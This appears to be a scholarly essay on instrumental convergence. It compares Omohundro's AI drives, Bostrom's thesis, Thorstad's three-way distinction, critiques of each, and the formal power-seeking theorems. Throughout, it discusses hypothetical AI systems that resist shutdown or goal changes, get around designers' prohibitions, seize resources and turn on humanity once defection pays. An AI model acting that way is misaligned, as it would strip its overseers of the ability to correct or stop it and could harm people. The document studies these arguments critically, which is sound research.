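# Which version of instrumental convergence a critic has to rebut

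## What instrumental convergence claims, and what "strongest version" can mean

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful. The usual candidates are survival, resources, information and power. The claim applies to any agent that chooses means to its ends, including humans, but most of the writing on it since 2008 is about artificial intelligence. If almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, even a machine with a harmless-looking goal could come into conflict with the people around it.

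A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps towards a final goal. Hardly anyone files a tax return for its own sake. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) mentions tax returns as a "fairly convergent instrumental goal" for people in modern societies. A violinist and a property developer may have quite different final goals, but both file because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly anything else they want.

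The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a chess robot whose only final goal is to win as many games as it can against good players. Nobody gave the robot a desire to survive or get money. But it can't win games while unplugged, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so staying plugged in and getting money become instrumental goals. A robot whose final goal was to prove theorems or make paperclips would have much the same instrumental goals, and "convergence" refers to this overlap.

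### The versions in circulation

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print February 2008), Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would have a set of "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom gave the idea its current name and its most quoted wording in a 2012 paper, and discussed it again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

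From the mid-2010s, researchers tried to prove a claim of this kind. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019; published version 2021), which shows that, under stated assumptions, most ways of assigning rewards to the states of a simple model world make it optimal to keep one's options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended this result to many decision procedures that do not always find the best option. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney restated the claim in terms of the general theory of rational choice and found "at least an element of truth" in it.

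Arguments for AI catastrophe use a much stronger claim, that AI agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) names this claim and separates it from two weaker ones that often appear with it.

### Three claims under one name

Bostrom's formal statement has two halves, joined by the word "implying". Certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations; and this implies, he says, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad splits the halves and adds a claim about degree:

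- Goal Realization: certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power over its future, and the loss would amount to an existential catastrophe.

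Goal Realization is about what would serve an agent's goals, while Goal Pursuit is about what the agent will do, and agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes compromises these values, but says he will not abandon them for a large instrumental gain.

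A little notation makes the gap plain. Let $G$ be a goal and $m$ a means, such as having a lot of money. Goal Realization requires only that the means help:

$$P(G \mid m) > P(G \mid \text{not } m)$$

An agent that maximises expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, applies a harder test before it acts. It goes after $m$ in a particular way only if doing so beats everything else it could do:

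$$E[U \mid \text{pursue } m] > E[U \mid a] \quad \text{for every alternative } a$$

Here $U$ counts everything the agent values, not just $G$. Suppose a stolen fortune would raise a novelist's chance of finishing her book from 50% to 80%, the finished book is worth 100 to her, and the harm and dishonesty of the theft count for minus 1,000. The money is then worth 30 to her, and the theft as a whole is worth minus 970. She passes the first test but doesn't steal the money, because the theft's total value to her is negative.

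Scruples are only one reason an agent might not pursue a means that would be useful to it. The agent also has to have goals and optimise for them. Thorstad notes that it is not obvious that AI systems do this, though he sets the point aside. The agent has to recognise that the means would help, which Bostrom expects to become more likely as intelligence rises. And even for an agent with no scruples, the means has to be worth the effort and resources it takes. Bostrom allows that agents without an easy way to gather resources may often find that gathering more is not worth it.

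Thorstad tells the bank story to explain why Goal Pursuit is harder to establish than Goal Realization, but it seems more relevant to the question of degree. Although he does not rob banks, he says he very much hopes for his monthly pay. He therefore pursues money, and counts as a case in favour of Goal Pursuit as it is worded. He does not, however, pursue money regardless of the harm to others, and that is the difference between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He describes this difference himself when he says that most people sometimes seek money or other kinds of power, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and very few seek total and permanent control over humanity. Few people seek such control partly because they expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing.

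An example about a human can show that an inference has a gap, but not how many artificial agents would be exceptions to it. Bostrom opens his paper by warning that human minds form a "small and fairly tight cluster" among possible minds. Omohundro's chess robot does have a motive to rob banks, and nothing in its goal counts against theft or murder. But Omohundro says the drives are likely to do harm if designers do not counter them with "prosocial terms" in the system's goals. Thorstad's law-abiding philosopher and Omohundro's thieving robot can therefore both be accurate portraits, since both find money useful but differ in what else they value. How many of the AI systems that people actually build will resemble the robot depends on training and design, and no definition of instrumental convergence can answer that.

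The logical relations among the claims determine what else a critic refutes by refuting one of them. An agent that pursues power to a catastrophic degree pursues power, so Catastrophic Goal Pursuit entails Goal Pursuit. Refuting Goal Pursuit therefore refutes both, but refuting only Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does not refute Goal Pursuit or Goal Realization. Neither Goal Realization nor Goal Pursuit entails the other. Agents can fail to pursue power that would be useful to them, and they could pursue power out of habit or confusion even where it did nothing for their goals. If Goal Realization turned out to be false, Goal Pursuit might still be true, but the usual reason for believing it would be gone.

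In practice, authors switch between these claims without saying so, and two people who cite Bostrom's thesis can have different claims in mind. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) credits Bostrom with the thesis that some subgoals are useful for "almost any final goal", which is Goal Realization alone, and Thorstad's footnotes collect three more restatements of the same sort. These restatements are weaker than Bostrom's formal thesis in that they drop the part about what agents will pursue, but stronger in that "almost any" goal is more than "a wide range" of them. Bostrom contributes to the confusion by writing "almost any" himself in the sentence that leads up to his formal statement.

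### Three senses of "strongest"

People often complain that skeptics have not dealt with the strongest version of the argument, but "strongest" can mean at least three things here.

Logicians call a claim stronger when it asserts more. "All swans are white" is stronger than "most swans are white", and so is easier to refute, because one black swan is enough. A claim can never be more probable than another claim it entails, so a version that is stronger in this sense is generally less credible. In everyday argument, people usually use "strongest version" to mean something close to the opposite, the best supported version, which is the hardest to refute. Sometimes they mean the version that a further conclusion depends on. For instrumental convergence, that conclusion is usually that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

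The chess robot can illustrate all three. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the case to a single conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none while switched off, then you should try to avoid getting switched off. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this, yet very smart people go on arguing against it. Read literally, the sentence gives them little to dispute, because it covers one goal and one obvious obstacle and doesn't specify how hard the player should try or who may be harmed by the attempt. "Should" does have to mean "has some reason to", since a player that also cared about obeying its owner might let the owner switch it off. On that reading, this is about the best-supported version of the thesis.

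The claim at the other extreme is that every AI system with a goal, including those already in use, will treat that goal as justifying any means. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, from the Utrecht University project Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), summarised Omohundro's paper in roughly this way, as a claim about "AIs of the kind we already have" whose goals "will always justify the means". This version asserts the most, and an ordinary chess program that does nothing to stop its user closing the window refutes it. It also goes further than Omohundro's abstract, which concerns "sufficiently advanced" systems and allows for countermeasures, although his phrase "of any design" does invite a sweeping reading.

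A third version, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, matters most to the case for catastrophe. It is the claim that a wide range of capable agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The obedient program on the laptop doesn't refute it, because the claim is about far more capable systems and an argument for catastrophe can allow many exceptions. As Thorstad presents it, the best-known such argument, by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, requires only that "some" misaligned systems seek power over humans. It is fair to ask Thorstad whether that argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit to hold for such a wide range of agents. Showing that an agent has a reason to avoid being switched off doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either. Whether the agent would also seek permanent control over humanity depends mostly on what else it values and what it is able to do.

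So a critic who points at the laptop has addressed the strongest version in the logician's sense but not in the other two. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he does not challenge the modest conditional. The charge that he has not addressed the strongest version is therefore true if "strongest" means hardest to refute, but false if it means the version that the case for catastrophe needs.

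A version that is strongest in the everyday sense can be hard to refute because it claims very little. Carlsmith, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, says that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", and if power just means the ability to achieve one's goals, no experiment could show otherwise. Tarsney's own defence is more substantial, but he warns that the truth he finds in the thesis may have "limited predictive utility". A critic who considered only the best supported version might find nothing to object to and still be no clearer about whether to worry about AI.

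This matters most to people who cannot judge the technical dispute themselves, some of whom have to act on it. Thorstad points to the international summit on AI risk that the British prime minister convened in 2023 and to the California legislature's passage of an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Few legislators can check a theorem about optimal policies, but like other outsiders, they can watch how fairly each side argues. An accusation of dodging the strongest version therefore counts heavily against the accused, though outsiders should give it little weight until they know which version the accuser means.

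An outsider can also check, without any mathematics, whether someone's argument and conclusion concern the same version. A critic who refutes the claim about every AI system and then declares the danger imaginary has changed versions. A defender also changes versions by answering a challenge to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit with the remark that a robot can't fetch coffee once it is dead. This comparison tests only how scrupulously someone argues, which doesn't establish whether they are right.

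It also matters whether a critic says that a claim is false or that nobody has shown it to be true. Tarsney describes the cases made by Thorstad and Dmitri Gallow, another skeptical philosopher, as "primarily negative", meaning that they find a lack of support for the thesis but do not claim to have disproved it. Thorstad objects that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a strong claim and needs an equally strong argument. A legislator could fully accept that objection and still want some protection in case the claim is true.

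## The two informal statements: Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Before anyone tried to prove a theorem about instrumental convergence, the case for it rested mostly on informal arguments in two short texts, a conference paper by Omohundro (2008) and an article by Bostrom (2012). Later writers often cite them together, as if they were interchangeable, and both arrive at much the same list of goals. But Omohundro derives the list from a theory of what machines become once they can rewrite themselves, while Bostrom asks what would be useful to an agent with almost any aim. A serious objection to one argument may therefore not apply to the other.

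### From a chess robot to a utility function

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the most compact version of his argument. It is the transcript of a ten-minute presentation he gave in Memphis in March 2008. After a talk on the ethics of military robots, another speaker had suggested that some of the audience might be wishing for chess machines instead. Omohundro answered that a chess robot could be dangerous too, because unless its designers were very careful, it would break into other computers to copy itself, steal resources, and resist anyone who tried to unplug it.

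Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. He says he doesn't care what the goal is, or whether the system is built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. A decade later, Responsible Intelligent Systems objected that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its programmers defined, so no amount of computing power could lead it to act outside that space. That is true of an ordinary chess program, which has no representation of plugs or owners. Omohundro's robot is different because, by definition, it chooses among actions in the physical world and can foresee some of their effects. The objection does show that the thought experiment assumes somebody has already built a machine that pursues chess across the whole physical world.

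Omohundro's argument begins with self-improvement. Changing its own software or hardware benefits a powerful system for longer than anything else it could do. A better learning algorithm, for example, improves every later game a chess-playing system plays. But such changes are also risky for the system, because a careless edit that shifted its goals would turn all its future effort towards something it doesn't now want. So Omohundro expects the system to study itself closely and work out what its goals are before it changes anything.

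Engineers may have left those goals implicit in an algorithm. A system that expects its successors to keep editing themselves has a reason to write the goals down clearly, so that the successors continue to serve them. This is easy with one goal, but if the owner also wants the robot to play checkers, the robot has to decide how many games of checkers are worth a game of chess. A utility function settles such questions by giving every outcome a number.

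Omohundro then brings in a theorem from economics that goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. He says that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, or it can be exploited into losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it will pay $100 for each move to a city it prefers. Starting in Memphis, it pays to move to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and ends up where it began but $300 poorer.

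Omohundro argues that people and animals survive despite many inconsistencies because markets and natural selection put pressure only on the mistakes that some competitor is currently exploiting. A machine that could inspect its own design would also look for mistakes that nobody exploits yet, and would have an incentive to remove them all, provided the repairs didn't take too many resources. As it removed more of them, its behavior would approach that of the rational agent in economics textbooks.

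The universal claim depends on the proviso about expense. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical examination of Omohundro's forecast, points out that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to maximise expected utility. The theorem describes a penalty for inconsistency. Whether a system will act to avoid that penalty depends on how likely it is to meet an exploiter and how many resources the repair would take, and Omohundro's talk contains no estimate of either.

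### What each drive is for

Once the robot has a utility function, Omohundro derives the remaining drives by asking what would leave it with less utility. Losing the function would be one of the worst outcomes. In his 2013 restatement, he imagines someone trying to make the chess robot value checkers as well. The robot resists because it would play less chess if it also cared about checkers.

Omohundro admits that a system might sometimes change its own utility function. It might value having a particular number stored there, and so write that number in. It might delete rarely used parts of the function to save storage. Or it might add a taste for revenge and show the addition to its rivals, so that its threats become credible; in the talk he credits this last case to Carl Shulman. By 2013 the list included a very poor system that takes payment to promote a marketer's products, and a criminal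 system that accepts law-abiding goals to stay out of prison. Omohundro calls such situations "rare and artificial". Yet he also says that systems can be induced to change their goals if the alternative is a shutdown, and a developer who can switch a system off can offer it that choice. The exception may therefore cover much ordinary engineering, at least while developers keep that power.

The robot also has to protect its measure of success. If its designers told it to maximize a register that counts games won, it could increase the number in the register without playing chess. Omohundro compares this to rats that refused food and kept pressing a lever that electrically stimulated their pleasure centres. He thinks designers can avoid the problem by defining utility over what happens in the world instead of over a number in memory.

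Self-protection is the drive that people quote most. Omohundro derives more specific habits from the robot's need to stay plugged in, such as hardening its body, storing its data redundantly and spreading copies over different places. Even on his account, how strongly the drive applies depends on what counts toward the goal. In 2012 he pointed out that a robot might value good chess by any player anywhere. If it met another player that was equally dedicated and could use its resources better, it would willingly sacrifice itself.

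The argument for acquiring resources is that almost every goal takes space, time, matter and usable energy, and more of them usually allow better results. The robot will also try to use what it has efficiently. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", if one more unit of computing power would add more expected wins when used on endgames than on openings, the robot should move computing power to endgames until the two gains are equal. Company managers follow the same rule when they divide a budget.

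Some of the drives depend on much more of the theory than others. Self-protection and resource acquisition require only a goal, some foresight and a means that helps. The prediction that systems will work out an explicit utility function and remove their inconsistencies depends on the whole argument from self-improvement to the theorem. Omohundro relies on that same argument when he says that systems of very different designs will end up alike.

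### "Of any design", "unless explicitly counteracted"

The abstract of the 2008 paper uses the phrases "of any design" and "unless explicitly counteracted", which are in tension because counteracting a drive is presumably a matter of design. The most natural way to reconcile them is to read Omohundro as describing a default. On this reading, no architecture is exempt merely because of how it works, but designers can deliberately remove or outweigh a drive.

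Omohundro suggests that doing so would be hard. In the talk he considers two ways to stop a system improving itself. Its designers could block access to its own code, but an intelligent system would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. Or they could give it a revulsion against changing itself, but it might then build a second machine to do the work. He compares this to whacking moles and calls it hopeless. In 2012 he gave a similar example about theft, in which the designers make the chess robot hate being within ten feet of a cash machine. It still has a reason to get money, so it robs people eleven feet away. If they teach it that taking things by force is wrong, it might hire somebody else to steal for it.

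These stories concern one kind of countermeasure, a narrow prohibition added to a system whose goals still conflict with it. Omohundro is more hopeful about goals that include other people's interests from the start. But he doesn't say what would count as explicit counteraction, which makes the 2008 claim difficult to test. For example, a very capable assistant might let its user shut it down because its developers trained it on thousands of examples of polite compliance, without ever considering self-preservation. A single such assistant would refute the claim if this training doesn't count as counteraction, but would be no evidence against it if the training does. A defender who decides whether it counts only after seeing how the assistant behaves makes the claim irrefutable.

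In 2012 Omohundro added a clarification that eases the difficulty but weakens the prediction. He wrote that the drives are economic, in the sense that a system does not have to obey them but loses something if it doesn't. On this reading, a chess robot that lets its owner unplug it still has a drive to survive, because complying means giving up games of chess, but another goal outweighs that drive. A drive in this sense is an incentive, and the claim that nearly every system has one is close to Goal Realization, the claim about usefulness. The Memphis talk's prediction that the chess robot "will try to stop you" falls under Goal Pursuit.

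### Bostrom's wording

Bostrom credits Omohundro with two pioneering papers but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He adds that his treatment also differs in "more substantial" ways, which he doesn't specify, though at least one is evident in his text.

Almost every noun in Bostrom's formal statement of the thesis is hedged. "Several instrumental values" would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". "Several" is compatible with a short list, "likely" allows for failures, and neither "many" nor "a wide range" has a stated threshold. The later power-seeking theorems were an attempt to replace such words with a count of reward functions.

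The inference from the first half of the thesis to the second, marked by the word "implying", requires further premises. Bostrom supplies one by defining intelligence as roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". That skill gives a better reason to expect agents to pursue useful means than cleverness alone would. But it doesn't show that the means will be worth what an agent gives up to get them, and Bostrom spends much of the article on cases where they aren't.

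The inference from goals to agents also has a gap. If something helps with a wide range of possible goals, it would help many possible agents. We can extend this conclusion to the agents people will build only if their goals are spread over that range, and engineers do not pick goals at random. Bostrom says in a footnote that nearly any combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but not necessarily easy to build in practice. The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and Nathaniel Sharadin have since tested the thesis using decision theory.

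The strength of the claim also varies within the article. In the abstract, Bostrom writes that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". In the sentence before the thesis, he writes that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to do so, and the thesis itself covers only "many" agents. Near the end, he writes that an agent would predictably pursue the convergent values, though its specific actions may be unpredictable. A critic who attacks an unhedged "will" can therefore quote Bostrom accurately, but it would be fairer to attack the sentence he sets apart and labels as his thesis, since hedges are usually what an author drops when writing an abstract.

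### Five values, with conditions attached

Bostrom gives five categories of convergent value: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. People who cite the thesis often repeat the list but leave out his conditions, which take up much of his discussion.

Survival is useful to an agent that has a goal about the future and could still advance that goal later. Bostrom says such agents would care about survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. A program that can make exact copies of itself may not mind losing one of them. Bostrom thinks the survival of its goals is more fundamental for such an agent, since a copy with the same goals will keep pursuing them.

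But Bostrom also lists reasons for an agent to change its goals deliberately. It may adopt keeping its promises as a final goal that others can verify, so that they trust it. Others may care what its goals are. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as to become compassionate. Storing part of its utility function may take more resources than that part is worth. These reasons clearly overlap with Omohundro's exceptions, although Bostrom doesn't call them rare.

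Omohundro and Bostrom disagree most clearly about cognitive enhancement. Bostrom grants that a clever bookmaker can drain money from an agent with incoherent beliefs, but he denies that this gives agents in general a strong reason to remove every incoherence. An agent that never bets, or expects to meet no such bookmakers, loses little by staying incoherent and saves the effort of correcting its beliefs. Similarly, an agent with good advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom also mentions the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain. He expects an agent to value enhancement very highly in one special case, when it has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

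Better technology is useful when it justifies the resources and effort needed to get it and learn to use it, and what counts as better depends on the agent's goals. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms, for example, may have had good instrumental reasons to do so. Here too, Bostrom is most confident about an unusual agent, the "singleton", a superintelligence without significant rivals.

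The strongest claims in the article are about what a singleton would do with resources. With mature technology, it could gradually settle much of the reachable universe by launching a single self-replicating probe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter for computers and defences. A modest goal may not limit an agent's use of resources either. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no alternative has a higher expected utility.

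One might think that impatience would stop the expansion, and Bostrom answers this in a footnote that a little notation makes clearer. Suppose the agent multiplies the value of anything that happens $t$ years from now by $\delta^t$, with $\delta$ below 1. A probe launched in year $t$ costs $c$, and after $k$ more years it yields resources worth $v$. The value of the launch as seen from today is

$$\delta^{t}\left(\delta^{k}v - c\right)$$

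The factor in front shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, but it never changes the sign of the bracket. If a launch is worthwhile today, an equally good launch in a hundred million years will be worthwhile too. Impatience can rule out expansion only through $\delta^k$, when a probe takes too long to produce a benefit.

All this assumes that the agent can expand easily and has no rivals. Bostrom makes an exception for agents that can't gather resources easily, and extends it to some that compete with others of similar power. He also says that nobody fully understands the strategic complications that arise when a superintelligence can't be sure it is alone. His conditions make the thesis more credible, but they also make it less applicable to the systems a reader is likely to have in mind, because it is most definite about a superintelligence without rivals and much less definite about one capable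 program among many.

### From the thesis to catastrophe

At the end of the 2012 article, Bostrom warns that "we cannot blithely assume" that a machine built to calculate the digits of pi would leave human interests alone. In many situations it would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove threats, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that humans may be threats and certainly are resources. The machine might behave well for as long as cooperation produced more digits, but it would turn on us as soon as it expected more digits from destroying humanity. Bostrom concludes that designers shouldn't rely on a machine's instrumental reasons to keep it safe.

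*Superintelligence*, published two years later, repeats the thesis almost word for word. It changes the article's "many intelligent agents" to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" and keeps the word "likely". "Situated" reflects the fact that an agent's reasons depend on its circumstances, as the conditions in the article already required.

The larger change is that Bostrom uses the thesis as a premise in an argument about human extinction. The book's next chapter, "Is the Default Outcome Doom?", combines it with two other premises. One is that the first superintelligence may gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and so be able to shape the future. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so this first system could easily have a goal that leaves no place for human values. Instrumental convergence implies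 that it would probably also have reasons to acquire resources without limit. Humans are made of usable matter and depend on much more of it, so Bostrom concludes that our extinction could easily follow.

A reader can accept the whole thesis and still reject this conclusion, most simply by denying that one system will get so far ahead of all the others. The argument for catastrophe is also about a single agent with unusual power. Since the thesis is about what many agents are likely to do, it gives us at best a probability that this one will act the same way.

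### Which finding would refute which claim

| | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design | Many intelligent agents, over a wide range of goals and situations |
| Modality | The drives will appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them | Agents are likely to pursue the values; in the abstract, they will |
| Rationality | Systems improve themselves towards maximising expected utility | Agents reason well about means and ends, and may tolerate some incoherence |
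| Refuting finding | One sufficiently advanced system that lacks a drive nobody counteracted | The values help with only a narrow range of goals, or most capable agents ignore them where they would help |

A single counterexample can refute Omohundro's claim, as long as people agree beforehand on what counts as sufficiently advanced and as explicit counteraction. Bostrom's claim already allows for exceptions, so refuting it takes a result about a whole population of goals or agents. Because Bostrom puts no number on "many", it won't be obvious when a critic has succeeded.

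Some writers treat the two statements as one. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, combines them into an "Omohundro–Bostrom theory", with the orthogonality thesis as one of its two cornerstones, and examines it from four directions, including moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. The joint name is harmless when an objection applies to both, such as the claim that every sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. But it hides Omohundro and Bostrom's disagreement about whether agents must become coherent.

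Carelessly combining the two statements can also produce a claim stronger than either. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* page states that a few goals are instrumental to almost all final goals and concludes that "all advanced AIs will pursue these instrumental goals". This argument combines Omohundro's universality with Bostrom's premise, but omits Omohundro's exception for countermeasures and Bostrom's "likely". A critic who refutes that conclusion has refuted a claim that people read and repeat, but not one that Omohundro or Bostrom made.

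### Must an advanced AI maximise expected utility?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023; final journal version 2025), the philosopher Adam Bales examines the step in Omohundro's argument that Bostrom avoids. He reconstructs it from three premises: any agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory is open to a series of trades that guarantees it a loss; advanced AI will not be open to such trades; and knowing that an AI behaves like a maximiser helps us predict what it will do. Riley Harris, in a summary for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, reports that Bales argues against all three.

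His case against the first premise turns on the axiom of continuity. Take three outcomes $A \succ B \succ C$, where $\succ$ means "is preferred to": two dollars, one dollar and death. Continuity requires that at some sufficiently small risk of death, the agent will take a gamble on two dollars over one dollar for certain. Now consider an agent that refuses at any odds, so that for every probability $p$ below 1

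$$B \succ pA + (1-p)C$$

Let $A^-$ be two dollars less a penny, which the agent still prefers to one dollar. It then also prefers $A^-$ to the gamble, so it will pay a penny to escape a risk of death, whether that risk is 10%, 1%, or one in a trillion. Paying may look foolish, but the agent gets a smaller risk for its penny each time, and it values that, so nobody has forced a guaranteed loss on it. Bales finds that no one has produced an exploitation argument that covers this axiom.

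The gap is narrower than it sounds. He suggests either dropping continuity and using a looser model of choice, or keeping it as a simplifying assumption. Another axiom, completeness, requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. He suspects that the exploitation argument for this axiom does work for predicting AI behaviour, but others doubt it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a rule of choice that protects agents with incomplete preferences from exploitative trades.

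The other two premises are more vulnerable. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Bales argues that behaving as a maximiser can demand a lot of a system and bring it little benefit, a drawback Omohundro mentioned in passing. Bales and several other writers also observe that many kinds of behaviour trivially count as utility maximisation, including that of an "agent" that does nothing, since one can assign the highest utility to doing nothing. This last point seems to me the most damaging of the three for Omohundro.

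If any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, we can't infer that an AI will want money or computers just from knowing that it maximises one. We also need to know what it values.

The drives can hold without the theorem. An agent with inconsistent preferences about cities may still need money to travel between them. Omohundro wrote in 2012 that the drives apply almost as strongly to systems with limited rationality, and gave the example of insects that avoid predators by pre-programmed reflex. This example supports his claim less than it seems to, because natural selection produced the reflex directly; the insect did not work out that survival would serve some other goal. Still, the means-end argument for self-protection does not depend on the theorem. Without the theorem, Omohundro loses his reason for thinking that systems of every design will converge on one rational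 architecture. Bostrom loses very little, because he had already said that incoherence may do an agent little harm.

### Conflict, bargaining and ethics

Two other early critics accepted that AI systems would have such drives and questioned whether trouble would follow. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers an AI that might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. A lower chance of success also weakens its motive to fight. Let $S$ be the value to the AI of a successful attack, $F$ the value of a failed one, $C$ the value of cooperation, and $p$ the chance of success. It does better by attacking only if

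$$pS + (1-p)F > C, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{C-F}{S-F}$$

If success is worth 100 to an AI, failure 0 and cooperation 60, the AI does better by cooperating unless its chance of success is above 60%. If humans can make cooperation worth 95, that threshold rises to 95%. Shulman therefore suggests that if developers can't make systems robustly safe, they might build ones whose demands are easy to satisfy, and make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI would get by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

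This is a good objection to hastily inferring that an AI with a drive for resources will go to war over them. It doesn't count against the drive itself, because an AI that trades for resources is still acquiring them. The objection also weakens as $p$ approaches 1, the case that worried Bostrom. Omohundro seems to agree on both points, since in 2012 he predicted a "peace-seeking drive" in agents that believe they could not take over their opponents. But a growing AI is difficult to bargain with, because it may accept terms while its chances are even and become dissatisfied with them once it is almost sure to win.

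Mark Waser, who wrote on machine ethics, argued in 2008 that ethical behaviour is an attractor for intelligent systems, meaning a pattern they tend to move towards and stay near. He reasoned that societies without cooperative norms tend not to survive, so a capable agent that has to live among others should end up with such norms. This is itself an argument from instrumental convergence, since it in effect adds cooperation to the list of things that are useful for almost any goal. If Waser is right, the list is less frightening than Omohundro's.

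The usual reply is that cooperation serves an agent's goals only in certain situations. Humans depend on living in groups, but a program that can copy itself and has no equals may not, and Bostrom's pi calculator cooperates only until doing so stops serving its goal. Waser has a partial answer, since he also wanted to build the desire to live and work with others into machines from the start. But designers who build in that desire have counteracted the drives, which Omohundro's definition allows. The attractor argument is most reassuring about a future with many AI systems of similar strength, where each has to take the others into account.

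### What Omohundro claimed later

Omohundro's later statements are worded more narrowly, although he doesn't present them as corrections. In 2013 he ascribes the drives to rational systems rather than to systems of every design. *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro 2013) also gives a new reason to expect such systems, arguing that military and economic pressures will lead designers to build approximately rational machines. This is a prediction about what people will want to build, and it could hold even if no machine ever rewrote its own code. But Omohundro did not give up the older argument, and in the same year he still described rationality as an attractor for self-improving systems.

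By 2016 Omohundro was defending the single sentence about the chess player who should avoid getting switched off. On his blog, Self-Aware Systems, he lists objections he had encountered, including that economics doesn't describe intelligence, that the argument anthropomorphises machines, and that it applies only to evolved systems or only to systems built on logic. These objections do little to weaken the sentence, which mentions neither economics nor evolution. Some of them are reasonable questions about the 2008 paper, which rests on economic theory and claims to cover every design. Omohundro gave the sentence the same title as that paper, so a reader who finds the sentence obvious could easily assume that the paper's larger claim is obvious too.

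## The power-seeking theorems: what is proved, and from what assumptions

Between 2016 and 2023, four papers replaced Bostrom's "many" agents and "wide range" of goals with definitions precise enough for proofs. No counterexample can refute a correct proof, so a critic of these theorems has to show either that real AI systems don't meet the assumptions or that the conclusion is weaker than people who cite it think.

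### An agent that doesn't care about a region

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) describe a universe divided into separate regions. Each region has a state, and at each step the agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. A resource here is anything that makes more actions available, so the term covers technology as well as energy and matter. The regions affect each other only in that the agent can spend resources from one region in another.

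The agent's utility is the sum of what it gets from the final state of each region:

$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent always carries out the best plan its resources allow. It is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ is constant, meaning that every state of the region is worth the same to it. It then acts in that region only to achieve something in other regions.

Let $u$ be the most value the agent can achieve in the other regions without resources from region $i$. Suppose it could gather more resources in region $i$ than it uses to do so, as solar panels return more energy than it took to make them. Suppose also that these resources would allow a plan in the other regions worth more than $u$. Then every optimal plan includes at least one action that produces resources in region $i$. This is because a plan without such an action achieves at most $u$ in the other regions, and it can't make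 up the difference in region $i$, where every state is worth the same.

The theorem also covers agents that care a little about the region. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in value to the agent between the region's best and worst states. The result still holds if the plan elsewhere is worth more than $u + \Delta_i$. Suppose the agent can get 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. If the region's best and worst states differ by 20, the agent takes the resources. If they differ by 50, the theorem doesn't settle what it will do.

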